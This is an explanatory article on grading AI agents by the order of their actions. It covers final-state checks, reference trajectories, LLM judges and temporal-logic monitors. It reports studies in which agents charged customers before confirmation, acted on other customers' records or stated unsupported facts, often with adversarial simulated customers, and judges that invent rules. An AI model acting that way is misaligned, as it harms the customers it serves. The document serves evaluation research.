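# Grading AI agent trajectories with temporal-logic specifications

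## Agent trajectories and the usual ways to grade them

Temporal-logic grading evaluates AI agents by the order of their actions. An evaluator writes rules about which actions must come before or after others, using a formal language designed for this, and a program checks the record of a run against them. The method suits tasks in which the right action does harm if taken at the wrong time. For example, an agent that charges a customer's card before asking permission has done something wrong, even if the customer later agrees. More common graders inspect the end result of a run, compare the run with a recorded correct one, or use another language model to judge it.

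### The agent, its environment and its log

An agent here is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a database query or a payment function, over several steps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on specifying and verifying agent behaviour, describes the model's job as selecting and sequencing tool calls. The model produces only text. When that text has the form of a tool call, the surrounding software runs the named function with the given arguments and returns the result. The model then reads the result and writes its next step, and it continues making calls and writing messages until the task ends.

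The environment is whatever the tools can read or change. In the airline domain of *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the environment is a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has thirteen tools, six of which can change the database. Each tool that reads or changes the database is a Python function, so the same call on the same data always has the same effect. A second language model plays the customer, with a private instruction describing the customer's identity and goal. It sees the agent's messages but none of the tool calls. A written policy sets out what the agent may do. The tools enforce some of that policy, for instance by returning an error when a payment method is missing from the customer's profile, and the agent is responsible for following the rest.

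A trajectory, or trace, is the ordered record of the messages, tool calls with their arguments, and tool results in one run. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also includes the model's reasoning in the trajectory, and distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, if an agent's final message says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

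Suppose an airline runs an agent that changes bookings, and a customer wants to add a second checked bag. The price follows τ-bench's airline policy, which gives a regular member in economy one free bag and charges $50 for each extra one. The log of a good run might look like this, with the messages summarized and the last column naming the events whose order matters.

| Entry | Type | Content | Event |
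|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer's message | Asks for a second bag on reservation K7QX2M; gives email and postcode | |
| 2 | Tool call | `verify_identity(email="ana.ruiz@example.com", zip="78750")` | |
| 3 | Tool result | `{"verified": true, "membership": "regular"}` | authenticate |
| 4 | Tool call | `get_reservation_details(reservation_id="K7QX2M")` | |
| 5 | Tool result | `{"cabin": "economy", "passengers": 1, "total_baggages": 1}` | read |
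| 6 | Agent's message | Offers to add one bag for $50 on the saved card; asks for a yes or no | propose |
| 7 | Customer's message | Agrees | confirm |
| 8 | Tool call | `update_reservation_baggages(reservation_id="K7QX2M", total_baggages=2, nonfree_baggages=1, payment_id="credit_card_5501")` | |
| 9 | Tool result | `{"total_baggages": 2, "charged": 50}` | update |
| 10 | Tool call | `send_notice(reservation_id="K7QX2M", text="One bag added, $50 charged")` | |
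| 11 | Tool result | `{"sent": true}` | notify |

Real logs are bulkier. In a sample airline run that Yao and colleagues print, one flight search returns four itineraries, with seats and fares in three cabin classes for every leg. Logs also differ from run to run, because the agent and the simulated customer are both language models that can change their wording or the order of their steps. A grader therefore has to handle many different records of work that is the same for the airline's purposes.

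### How the usual graders reach a grade

A final-state check examines only the environment after the run. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, is the standard example. Each task specifies the database changes a correct agent would make. After the run, a program applies those changes to a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left. The agent passes if the two are identical. In the baggage case, the expected database shows two bags on the reservation and a $50 charge, and any run that ends in that state passes. The agent can make any number of lookups, since they don't change the database.

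The comparison makes sense only if the task has a single right outcome. If a customer's instruction doesn't specify a payment method, two correct runs could charge different cards. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trial conversations and reworded the instructions until they were certain no ambiguity remained. Their check also searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed, such as an exact dollar amount.

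The name of the benchmark does not fully determine the grader. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, keep the database comparison and the search for required facts, and add other criteria that the author of a task can choose from:

- assertions about the final state, such as whether a phone line has service;
- plain-language statements about the conversation, such as whether the agent diagnosed the fault;
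- action matching, which tests whether each required call occurs somewhere in the trajectory.

*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) uses the τ²-bench airline tasks and counts a run as a success only if the final database exactly matches the one from a reference execution. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a separate implementation of the benchmark, grades the airline tasks by checking the tool calls and having a model decide whether the agent met the task's goals, although it compares databases for most tasks in the newer banking domain. Two airline scores reported under the τ²-bench name can therefore come from different kinds of grader.

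A second approach grades the steps an agent takes as well as the result. A program compares the agent's run, step by step, with a reference trajectory, which is a recording of a correct run. In Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, the exact-match metric is 1 if the agent made the same tool calls as the reference in the same order, and 0 otherwise. LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* documents AgentEvals, an open-source package with several modes that differ in strictness. The developer hard-codes the reference as a list of messages and tool calls. In strict mode, the run must contain the same messages and calls in the same order, although the wording of the messages may differ. Unordered mode accepts the same calls in any order. Superset mode also allows calls that are not in the reference, while subset mode forbids them. By default, two calls match only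 if their arguments also match, so an agent that adds the bag to the wrong reservation fails in every mode.

An LLM judge is a language model that reads a trajectory and grades it. The judge in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) uses rubrics, short statements that a developer writes and the judge marks yes or no. A sample rubric in ADK's *Evaluation Criteria* requires the agent to call a geocoding tool before it calls a weather tool, so a rubric can express an order. ADK runs the judge on each rubric several times (five in the documentation's example), takes the majority answer, and averages the answers over all rubrics. A variant for whole conversations gives the judge the full dialogue, including tool calls, and collects its verdicts once, at the end. The developer needs neither a reference run nor a unique final state. Anthropic lists flexibility and a grasp of nuance among the strengths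 of such graders. Among their weaknesses, it lists verdicts that can vary between readings, a higher cost than code, and the need to calibrate the judge against human graders.

### Four runs and three rules

The table below shows the run from the log above, T1, and three other ways the baggage request could have gone. These three differ from T1 in their order or their ending.

| Run | Events in order | Final database |
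|---|---|---|
| T1 | authenticate, read, propose, confirm, update, notify | bag added, $50 charged |
| T2 | authenticate, read, update, propose, confirm, notify | bag added, $50 charged |
| T3 | read, authenticate, propose, confirm, read, update, notify | bag added, $50 charged |
| T4 | authenticate, read, propose, decline | unchanged |

The airline has three rules:

1. The agent makes no update before the customer confirms it.
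2. The agent makes no update before it has authenticated the customer.
3. After every update, the agent sends the customer a notice.

The first comes from τ-bench's airline policy, which requires the agent to list the details of any change to the booking database and obtain an explicit yes before making it. The second is a looser form of a rule in the benchmark's retail policy that requires the agent to authenticate every customer at the start of the conversation, by email address or by name and postcode, even if the customer has already supplied a user ID. The third is an addition and, unlike the other two, creates a duty that begins when the update happens.

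Only T2 breaks a rule, and it breaks only the first. The agent adds the bag and charges the card before describing the change and asking whether to go ahead. The customer says yes, having wanted the bag anyway, and the database ends up the same as in T1. If the customer had refused because of the price, the airline would have owed a refund. T2 is an ordering failure, which means that an action happens before something that must come first, or that something required after an action never happens. T2 is the first kind. A copy of T1 that stopped after the update without notifying the customer would be the second.

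T3 reaches the same outcome through different steps. The agent opens the reservation as soon as the customer gives the reservation number, and verifies the customer's identity before proposing anything. After the customer agrees, it rereads the reservation in case something has changed, then makes the update and sends the notice. T3 satisfies all three of this airline's rules, which restrict only updates. It would fail a stricter rule that authentication must precede data access, which Dantas and colleagues give as an example of an ordering constraint.

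In T4 the customer hears the price and declines. The agent changes nothing, so it cannot violate any rule about updates, and the unchanged database is the right result for a customer who did not want to pay.

A final-state check gives T1, T2 and T3 the same grade because they leave the same database. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn full marks on their benchmark without asking for confirmation. Comparison with a reference trajectory does no better here, but the problem depends on the matching mode. With T1 as the reference, strict matching of messages and tool calls rejects both T2 and T3. If the program compares only the list of tool calls over the whole conversation, T2 passes even an exact match, because it makes the same four calls as T1 in the same order. Only the messages in which the agent asks and the customer agrees have moved. Matching in any order, with extra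 calls allowed, passes both T2 and T3.

ADK has a setting between these extremes, which requires the expected calls to appear in the expected order but allows other calls between them. That order still comes from one recorded run, including any parts of it that were incidental. In T1, for example, the agent happened to authenticate before it read the reservation, although the airline's rules don't require that order.

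An LLM judge with the three rules in its rubric might well classify all four runs correctly. But its grades would depend on how it interpreted the logs, and another reading might produce different grades.

Developers have run into the same gap in practice. A proposal on LangChain's forum, *Solving "Silent Failures" with a Causal Precedence Evaluator for Agent Trajectories*, describes three runs with much the same structure as T1, T3 and T2. Exact matching would reject the valid alternative route, and matching in any order could accept the unsafe one. The proposal calls for a deterministic check, looser than exact matching but stricter than any-order matching, that tests only whether the necessary steps came first. The airline likewise needs a grader that can distinguish T2 from T1 without failing T3.

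## What final-state checks and reference trajectories miss

τ²-bench grades a run by rebuilding databases from the log. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, an audit of the software that grades agents, describes the benchmark as replaying both the agent's calls and the reference solution in fresh environments. For the second-bag request, the steps are:

1. The agent and the simulated customer talk until the conversation ends, and the harness (the program that runs the benchmark) saves the trajectory.
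2. The harness loads a fresh copy of the starting database and repeats the agent's recorded tool calls on it.
3. It loads another fresh copy and runs the reference solution, which here is a single call to `update_reservation_baggages` for two bags, one of them paid for with the saved card.
4. It compares the two databases, which must be identical.

Step 2 repeats four calls for T2, but only the update changes anything, so T2 passes. A copy of T1 in which the agent never sent the notice would also pass, because sending the notice doesn't change the airline's database.

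### Why no final-state check can separate T1 from T2

A final-state check grades a run using only the state at its end. T1 and T2 end in the same state, so any such check gives them the same grade.

The argument holds whether *g* is an exact comparison, a list of assertions or a human expert who inspects every table. The grader can pass both runs and miss the ordering failure, or fail both and penalize an agent that did everything right.

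Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, divide an agent's actions into reads, writes and communications, and only writes change the environment. If the tools are deterministic, two runs that start from the same database and make the same writes in the same order will end with the same database, whatever lookups and messages come in between. A final-state check therefore can't test a rule about when a lookup or message happens relative to a write, and all three of the airline's rules are of this kind. The order of two writes can sometimes be recovered from the final database, for example when two purchases compete for the last $100 on a gift card.

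Some of τ²-bench's other criteria check more than the database. Barres and colleagues divide the state of a task into the world, which is the databases, and the history, which is a log of every action, observation and message. The argument above applies to criteria that check only the world, such as the assertions that are the sole criterion for the telecom tasks. Action matching uses the history but ignores the order of the calls. A plain-language assertion could require that the customer agreed before the update, but a person or a model would then have to interpret the conversation.

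### Audit logs and stricter tools

An airline could answer the argument by recording the order of events in the state. If the database stored every event with its time, including the customer's confirmation, T1 and T2 would end in different states. For a single precedence rule, two extra fields on the reservation would be enough: the time of the confirmation and the time of the charge.

The problem arises at step 4, because T3 authenticates later than T1 and makes an extra lookup, so its log would differ from the reference log and an exact comparison would fail it. Even a repeat of T1 would differ because its timestamps would change. Instead of comparing databases, the grader would have to test whether the confirmation's entry comes before the charge's, which is already an ordering rule applied to a trajectory stored in a table. The customer's yes also has to be logged, and if the agent does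 this through a tool, an agent that never asked could still record a yes.

Another answer is to make the tools refuse calls that come too early. The update tool could return an error until `verify_identity` has succeeded. Then no run could break the airline's second rule, and the grader wouldn't need to test it. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of rule violations by τ²-bench's agents, recommends this for rules about ownership, argument values and the order of calls. Benchmarks deliberately leave some such rules to the agent. Yao and colleagues explain that τ-bench's booking tool doesn't calculate how many bags a customer must pay for. The agent fills in the number, much as a human agent might.

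Refusal works less well for the other two rules. The update tool receives a reservation number, bag counts and a payment method, and none of these shows whether the customer agreed. A `confirmed` argument would come from the agent, as the log entry does. Quan and colleagues accept that confirmation remains the model's responsibility, with testing as the main safeguard. The notice isn't due until after the update, so there is no early call to refuse.

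A final-state check also misses mistaken calls that the system refuses. An agent that tries the update, gets an error, authenticates and tries again ends with the same database as an agent that authenticated first. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how far runs get before the first call that cannot execute, for example because a precondition doesn't hold. One agent in the study, running on GPT-5.4, wrote a plan and followed it without checking it. It reached the right result in 94% of 200 tasks from BFCL v3, a function-calling benchmark, but 53% of its runs contained at least one call that could not execute. When a model checked the plan before execution, that share fell to 6%. This measure would still pass T2, though, because the premature update executes without an error.

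### How much the final state missed in AgenTest

Quan and colleagues tested the airline, retail and telecom agents of τ²-bench, running each on both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. Their system, AgenTest, first uses a language model to extract the rules an agent should follow from its instructions and tool descriptions. The model then adds rules that a business would presumably expect, such as that customers may change only their own reservations. After removing duplicates and rules that didn't fit the environment, AgenTest had 369 left.

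It split these into 551 narrower ones, each with a situation (Given), a request (When) and the behaviour that should follow (Then). For instance, the airline's rule allowing cancellation on any of four grounds became four cases in which the agent may cancel and two in which it must not.

For each narrow rule, AgenTest tries to set up a conversation where the rule applies. It finds or edits a suitable database record, gives a simulated customer a matching task, and records what the agent does. This worked for 504 of the 551 rules, and each of those 504 was tested in three rounds, for 1,512 runs per model. The customer cooperated in the first round and, in the other two, followed strategies from a library of 67 that make agent mistakes more likely. One strategy for confirmation rules has the customer agree before the agent has listed the details.

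The agents violated 89 distinct rules on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 on Qwen-3.8-Flash, counting only violations that two authors confirmed by hand. τ²-bench's own 278 tasks exposed violations of 5 rules on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 8 on Qwen-3.8-Flash. Most of the difference comes from the strategies, since the cooperative customers in the first round exposed only 6 broken rules on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The totals therefore measure how many rules an agent can be led to break, and are little evidence of how often it would break them with ordinary customers.

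In 60% of the runs with a confirmed violation on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 59% on Qwen-3.8-Flash, the database ended in a state that a compliant run could also have produced, so a final-state check could not have detected the violation. Most of these runs left the database unchanged (42% and 37% of all runs with a violation). The rest, about a fifth of all runs with a violation, resemble T2. In these, the agent made a database change that a compliant agent might also have made, but did so, for example, without first getting an explicit yes.

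These percentages cover every sort of violation, and only some violations concern order. Quan and colleagues sort the broken rules by what the agent did wrong:

| What the agent did | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Used an invalid or unsourced argument value | 43 | 46 |
| Acted despite a state, condition or limit that forbade it | 13 | 22 |
| Acted before a required confirmation or check | 12 | 25 |
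| Acted on another customer's record | 9 | 10 |
| Transferred the customer at the wrong time, or acted after a transfer | 6 | 10 |
| Stated unsupported facts or omitted disclosures | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 121 |

The third row, "missing prerequisite", contains the clear ordering failures, which make up 13% of the broken rules on one model and 21% on the other. Some of the faulty transfers are probably ordering failures too. A rule about order would not catch most of the invalid arguments, the largest group. The 60% figure pools all six groups, so it can't be used to determine what share of ordering failures a final-state check misses.

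The missing prerequisites are hard to excuse because every one broke a rule stated in the agent's instructions or tool descriptions. But the agent was never given 45 of the 89 rules broken on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, or 44 of the 121 broken on Qwen-3.8-Flash. Quan and colleagues count those as defects of the whole system, which may need to be fixed in the prompt or the tools.

### How AgenTest decides that a rule is broken

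AgenTest finalizes its checks before each run. It turns constraints on arguments, database states and the order of events into small programs. Constraints on the conversation stay in plain language, and an LLM judge uses the ordered trajectory to decide whether they were met. The judge must quote its evidence, and if the quotation isn't in the trajectory, the check remains undecided.

In the first-round tests, 492 of 579 checks (85%) were programs. In our airline example, a program could check whether authentication came before the update, but the judge would have to decide whether the customer's words amounted to agreement, and to which change.

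This combination was fairly accurate. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash it reported 195 violations, of which human reviewers confirmed 161, a precision of 82.6%. Precision was 90.4% in the rounds with difficult customers, but the remaining figures imply that only 19 of the 38 reports from the cooperative round were right. Such a checker may therefore be less precise on ordinary traffic, where real violations are rarer. Quan and colleagues do not report precision separately for the programs and the judge, so we can't tell which of the two made the errors. For comparison, the reviewers found a rule violation in only 7 of the 28 runs that τ²-bench's own grader failed. An agent can fail a task without breaking any rule, so a final-state grade is a poor guide to compliance whether the run passes or fails.

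The rules themselves were sometimes wrong. Two annotators, with a third to settle disagreements, judged 88.0% of the 551 correct. All of those from tool descriptions were correct, as were 91.2% of those from the agents' instructions, but the share fell to 80.6% for rules that the language model had inferred from general knowledge of the business. The 66 errors had three causes:

- 30 rules had no support in their source, such as one that refused post-office-box addresses;
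- 19 contradicted the documentation, such as one that forbade duplicate items in an exchange although the tool allows them;
- 17 left out a condition, such as one that let the agent compensate a gold member who had not complained.

A checker that applied these rules automatically would report violations by agents that had behaved correctly. The study's final counts are partly protected from these false reports because reviewers compared each run with the source of the rule, but an airline that ran the same checks without reviewers would not have that protection.

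Two other studies report higher rates of hidden violations, but they define violations more broadly. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 judge τ-bench runs by three models and found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes. Their criteria include whether the agent described the policy accurately and reported data faithfully, and for one model, Mistral-Large-3, such false statements were the main type of violation.

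In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) examined 58 runs in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned full marks on τ²-bench, and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). The most common violation across that model's runs, accounting for 449 of 723 recorded instances, was messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which the benchmark's instructions forbid. Quan and colleagues left that rule out of their counts because their agents broke it so often, in 69% and 32% of first-round runs. Neither the 78% nor the 83% can be used to estimate how often agents act in the wrong order.

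### A grader that changed the database it was grading

Chen found a setup in which the grader didn't read the state the agent left, contrary to what we have assumed so far. The reward function of the original τ-bench fingerprints the agent's database, then resets it and runs the reference solution in it to compute the correct fingerprint. It returns a grade without restoring the agent's final state. This doesn't affect the first grade, but if another program calls the function later, the database still holds the reference solution's result, so the function compares the reference solution with itself.

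Chen's own harness scored runs this way, after each session had ended. In a minimal reproduction, an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check. Chen recovered the true grades of 4,320 retail runs by replaying the agents' recorded tool calls on clean databases. Database passes fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

The error also distorted the ranking, because it had raised some agents' scores more than others'. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 34 percentage points and dropped from first of four to third, while Qwen3.7-Plus lost 25 and moved from second to first. Its lead over the new runner-up is too small to be conclusive. These corrections apply to Chen's archive and to other harnesses that grade a second time, but not to the scores that τ-bench's own runner reports.

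The same defect can corrupt the trajectory. The reward function adds the reference solution's calls to the environment's list of actions, where they look like the agent's own. According to an issue report Chen cites, 1,523 of 2,334 airline records in HAL, a public archive of agent trajectories, contain such additions. In 58 records, the log shows the complete reference sequence even though the agent called no tools. A checker that tested the order of calls in those logs would grade actions the agent never took. Chen avoided the problem by using the calls saved at each step of the agent's message loop.

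τ²-bench's fresh environments prevent this contamination, but replay has difficulties of its own. Some tools return results that depend on the time, so a replayed message can differ from the original. Others report an error after they have already saved a change. A strict replay can then fail altogether, and a lenient one can credit the agent with a state it didn't produce.

### What reference matching does with T1, T2 and T3

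A reference trajectory does contain an order, so comparing runs with one escapes the same-final-state argument. With T1 as the reference, the four modes of LangChain's AgentEvals package give these results:

| Mode | What the run must contain | T2 (charges before asking) | T3 (valid alternative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | The same messages and calls, in the same order | rejects | rejects |
| Unordered | The same calls, in any order | accepts | rejects |
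| Subset | No calls beyond those in the reference | accepts | rejects |
| Superset | At least the calls in the reference | accepts | accepts |
| What the airline needs | | reject | accept |

No mode produces the results in the last row. Unordered and subset modes accept the unsafe run and reject the safe one, T3. They reject T3 only because of its second lookup, and only if the matcher counts a repeated call as an extra one. Without that lookup, they would accept both runs. Superset mode treats the two runs alike even with the lookup.

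LangChain's documentation recommends strict mode for cases such as requiring a policy lookup before the agent authorizes an action. Strict mode enforces that requirement, but it also enforces every other feature of the recorded sequence. Unordered mode is for calls whose order is irrelevant, such as checking a city's weather and its events. The baggage request falls between these cases because order matters for only some of its steps. The package also lets a developer loosen the comparison of arguments, but that changes which calls count as equal, not how order is treated.

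A developer could keep strict mode and supply several references, accepting a run that matches any of them. Rezaeian and colleagues note that many tool-using tasks allow more than one valid order, as this small request does. Suppose each event happens once, and the agent must read the reservation before quoting a price, quote it before the customer can agree, and send the notice last. Authentication can still come before the lookup, before the offer, before the customer's answer, or just before the update, so the developer needs four references. T3 matches none of them because it reads the reservation twice, and each further lookup that an agent might reasonably make would require more references. The airline's second rule covers all these cases by requiring only that authentication come before the update.

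## How reliably LLM judges detect errors of order

To reject T2 and accept T3 reliably, an LLM judge has to manage three things:

1. It must recognise the relevant events: that `update_reservation_baggages` is an update, and that the customer's answer to the offer is a confirmation.
2. It must remember them. On reaching the update, the judge needs to know whether a confirmation came earlier, possibly many pages back.
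3. It must apply the rule to their order. T2 contains both an update and a confirmation, so a judge that only looks for the two events will pass it.

### What the judge can see

Many judges read only the user's request and the agent's final reply, so they cannot see what the agent did, let alone in what order. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes an agent that had to find out whether a certain page existed in a company's wiki. The agent answered that it did not, but the page did exist and the agent had never opened it. Flynt showed the question and answer to two other models. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.9 out of 1, and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. Kimi-K2.6 also credited the agent with checking all the wiki activity for the relevant date.

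GroundEval doesn't use a judge. It compares the recorded tool calls with a list of places the agent needed to search, and it gave this run 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the trajectory. The agent had broken a kind of precedence rule, which requires it to search before claiming that something is absent. But the two judges never saw the tool calls, so the case is little evidence of how well they would have read a trajectory.

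Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured the same limit over hundreds of runs at a simulated refund desk. A correct run there has six steps: verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, refund or escalate, and reply. A program made faulty copies of correct runs by changing one thing in each, such as issuing the refund without the eligibility check. Each of the six types of fault had 50 runs, and four types left the final reply unchanged.

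A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs in each of those four types. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because the requests and replies were identical.

The same model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, did far better when it had every step and instructions to check each one. It is small and old by current standards, but it flagged all 200 of these faults, including every missing eligibility check, and none of 100 correct runs. It also caught the runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy, a fault that none of the eight rules in Mohammadi's rule-based checker covered. So on short logs with a written procedure, even a small judge can detect a missing prerequisite.

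The judge did less well on mistakes that an agent made on its own. Mohammadi ran the 14-billion-parameter model on the refund desk 60 times, and the checker found 13 runs faulty. In all 13, the agent stopped before taking a required action. The judge flagged 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 early stops that the program had inserted. In the 7 it missed, the agent looked up the order and then replied as if the matter were settled. Breaking the airline's third rule would look much the same, since the log has no entry for a notice that the agent never sent. The agent and the judge were the same model here, which may have made the judge more lenient.

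### Separating recognition from reasoning

Mohammadi's logs are short enough to remember easily. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) tests judges on harder logs, with a comparison designed to separate failures to recognise events from failures to reason about their order.

The logs came from several LLM agents in three text environments. Trucks is a planning problem with 20 packages to deliver, TextWorld is a cooking game, and the ScienceWorld task is an experiment with a thermometer. The agents had instructions to follow 27 rules in Trucks, four in TextWorld and five in ScienceWorld. Some were precedence rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. Others governed the next step, such as examining an item in TextWorld immediately after picking it up.

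Each auditing method had to go through a complete log and find every violation. The methods differ in who does which part of the work:

| Method | Recognises the events | Remembers them and applies the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot judge | LLM | LLM |
| Few-shot judge | LLM, helped by examples | LLM, helped by examples |
| Few-shot judge with labels | program, without errors | LLM, helped by examples |
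| LLM labeller with monitor | LLM | monitor |
| Ground truth | program, without errors | monitor |

The examples showed one to three cases of an agent keeping or breaking each rule. The monitor is a program that updates a formal version of each rule after every step and reports when a rule is broken. Alamdari and colleagues list seven models: Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored each method over 40 runs with F1, which combines precision (the share of a method's findings that are right) and recall (the share of the true findings it makes).

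The LLM labeller with the monitor scored highest in all three environments. Even with a small model as the labeller, it scored higher than the largest models used as judges. The judges missed some violations and flagged some steps that complied.

The judges with labels were given the propositions that were true at each step and told to treat them as fact. If judges failed mainly because they misread events, the labels should have raised their scores. They didn't do so reliably, so much of the difficulty must lie in remembering the events or applying the rules to them. The labels also made the prompt longer, which may have cancelled some of their benefit.

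The same models were mostly good at recognising events when that was their only task. They labelled about 98% to 99% of propositions correctly in ScienceWorld and 87% to 99% in TextWorld, but only 77% to 79% in Trucks, where the smallest and largest models were almost equally accurate. Even in Trucks, the monitor using these labels did better than the judges.

However, the ground truth favours the monitor because it came from the same monitor with perfect labels. The labeller-and-monitor method could therefore lose points only through bad labels, while a judge could also lose points by reading a rule differently from the formula. For example, one ScienceWorld rule forbids looking around twice in a row. If an agent looks around three times in a row, the monitor flags the second look but not the third, because it restarts a rule after each violation. A judge that flags both has followed the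 rule's wording but still gets a false positive. This makes the size of the monitor's lead less certain than the lead itself, though how much it matters depends on how often the agents repeated their mistakes.

### Longer gaps, more rules and busier steps

For a second experiment, Alamdari and colleagues generated artificial logs of unambiguous events. Each step was a sentence such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". The attributes were random, so a judge couldn't use experience to predict what came next. The judge only had to decide, without tools, whether the whole log satisfied a rule. Half the logs did, so guessing would be right half the time. The experiment left out the monitor because it makes no mistakes on such rules when the labels are correct.

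The simple rule was that event A must happen at some point and event B at some later point. The complex rule was a branching version of this, in which any of 16 sequences of events would do, all ending in the same event. Alamdari and colleagues made the task harder in three ways:

| What they varied | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between the relevant events, from 1 to 1,000 | smaller models decline from a gap of about 10 and end near chance; frontier models stay accurate | frontier models decline with distance; smaller models end near chance |
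| Number of rules to check at once, from 1 to 20 | accuracy falls, notably for smaller models | frontier models decline too |
| Number of things described in each step | smaller models decline; frontier models hold up | frontier models decline too |

With the simple rule, the strongest models could find B even when it came 1,000 steps after A, but they had trouble when they also had to keep track of several partly completed sequences. In the gap test, the log grew with the gap, so the smaller models' decline could come from the log's length as much as from the distance between the events.

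The airline's rules are closer in difficulty to the simple rule but differ in form. "A happens, then B" is satisfied by one pair of events, while "no update before a confirmation" has to hold for every update. A further test included rules more like the airline's, such as "whenever a triangle appears, a blue item must eventually appear" and "whenever a square appears, no fox may appear until a circle does." Alamdari and colleagues worded each rule informally, then precisely, then precisely with its temporal-logic formula attached. None of the three versions reliably improved accuracy across models and rules, so adding the formula to the prompt is no substitute for evaluating it with a program.

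### Newer models and longer logs

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger. Newer results suggest that long inputs are less of a problem for the best models. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), GPT-5.6 picked the better of two answers about 81% of the time, whether the accompanying text was 4,000 or 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. A judge with 4 billion parameters started at 78%, lost about 20 points at 8,000 tokens and fell to 44% at 64,000, though the last figure comes from only nine items. Choosing between two answers is easier than checking a rule against every action in a log, so GPT-5.6's accuracy may not stay as steady on that task.

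Tests on trajectories are less encouraging. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that on the longest quarter of its trajectories, judges lost more accuracy in locating the first error than in grading individual steps, although frontier models lost less than small open ones. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges, the newest of them Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with human annotators on runs by coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with the humans on narrow checks, such as whether the agent had read a certain file. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking every action through a long log and judging the combined result.

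Newer models aren't always better at finding the step where a run went wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) put one error into each of a set of 30-step trajectories and asked judges to name the step. GPT-4.1 was right 58.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5, a much later model, 57.2%. When a longer prompt also had them identify the responsible agent and the type of error, they scored 50.8% and 51.4%. Their wrong answers were mostly steps after the error. A judge making a similar mistake on T2 would blame the agent for asking permission late, when the violation is the update two steps earlier.

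A judge can also be too strict. One common error in *AgentProcessBench* is that the judge marks a correct step as wrong because it reads too much into a rule or invents a constraint. A judge could easily make this error on T3. The airline's rules restrict only updates, so the agent may open a reservation before verifying the customer, but doing so looks careless.

Part of the difficulty is the amount of text. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had a 12-billion-parameter model read each trajectory once and write a chronological summary of what the agent did. The same model then checked policies using only the summary. Compared with giving the model the full trajectory, this produced significantly better results on four of eight sets of policies and no significant difference on the other four.

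The longest logs in this comparison had a median length of about 28,000 tokens, while the summaries had a target length of about 1,100. One policy forbade emailing anyone the user had not mentioned. Nagarajan and colleagues measured how well the model's suspicion scores separated runs that broke this policy from runs that followed it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.84 with the summary and 0.59 with the full log. A 31-billion-parameter model reading the full log scored 0.63, so a shorter record helped more than a larger model. None of the policies concerned the order of actions, so the gains apply to finding and remembering events.

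### Judges that catch most errors

In the most favourable results, LLM judges find nearly all the errors that humans find. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a research agent's traces in which experts had already marked the errors. They used a separate judge for each aspect of the agent's work, such as keeping to its plan or calling tools correctly. Most of the judging used Claude 4 Sonnet with high reasoning effort. In the test set, the judges together found 267 of the 281 marked errors (95%), including all 129 high-impact errors, and correctly located 241 in the trace. The baseline, a single judge from the benchmark that supplied the traces, found 154 errors and located 138.

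Jia and colleagues helped their judges by removing repeated messages from the traces, describing the agent's design to each judge and including one or two worked examples. Their judges also had narrower tasks than the baseline, which had to detect, locate and classify every kind of error at once. This fits the finding by Alamdari and colleagues that judges do worse when they check many rules together. An airline using an LLM judge would probably get better results by asking about its three rules one at a time.

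The 95% figure is limited evidence about order. The errors are of all kinds, from invented data to wasted steps, and there is no separate count of ordering failures. Some of the judges did consider order. The tool-calling judge, for instance, checked whether a call's preconditions held.

The 95% also counts only errors that humans had already marked, so it doesn't measure how often the judges objected to correct steps. The study's precision figure, 51% for the plan-adherence judge, doesn't measure this either. The accuracy reported beside it can be reproduced only if the 281 marked errors are the entire sample, which means a "false positive" in that calculation is a real error that the annotators had assigned to a different judge.

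False alarms matter because a judge that flags every run will catch every error. Mohammadi's weakest judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 of the correct ones.

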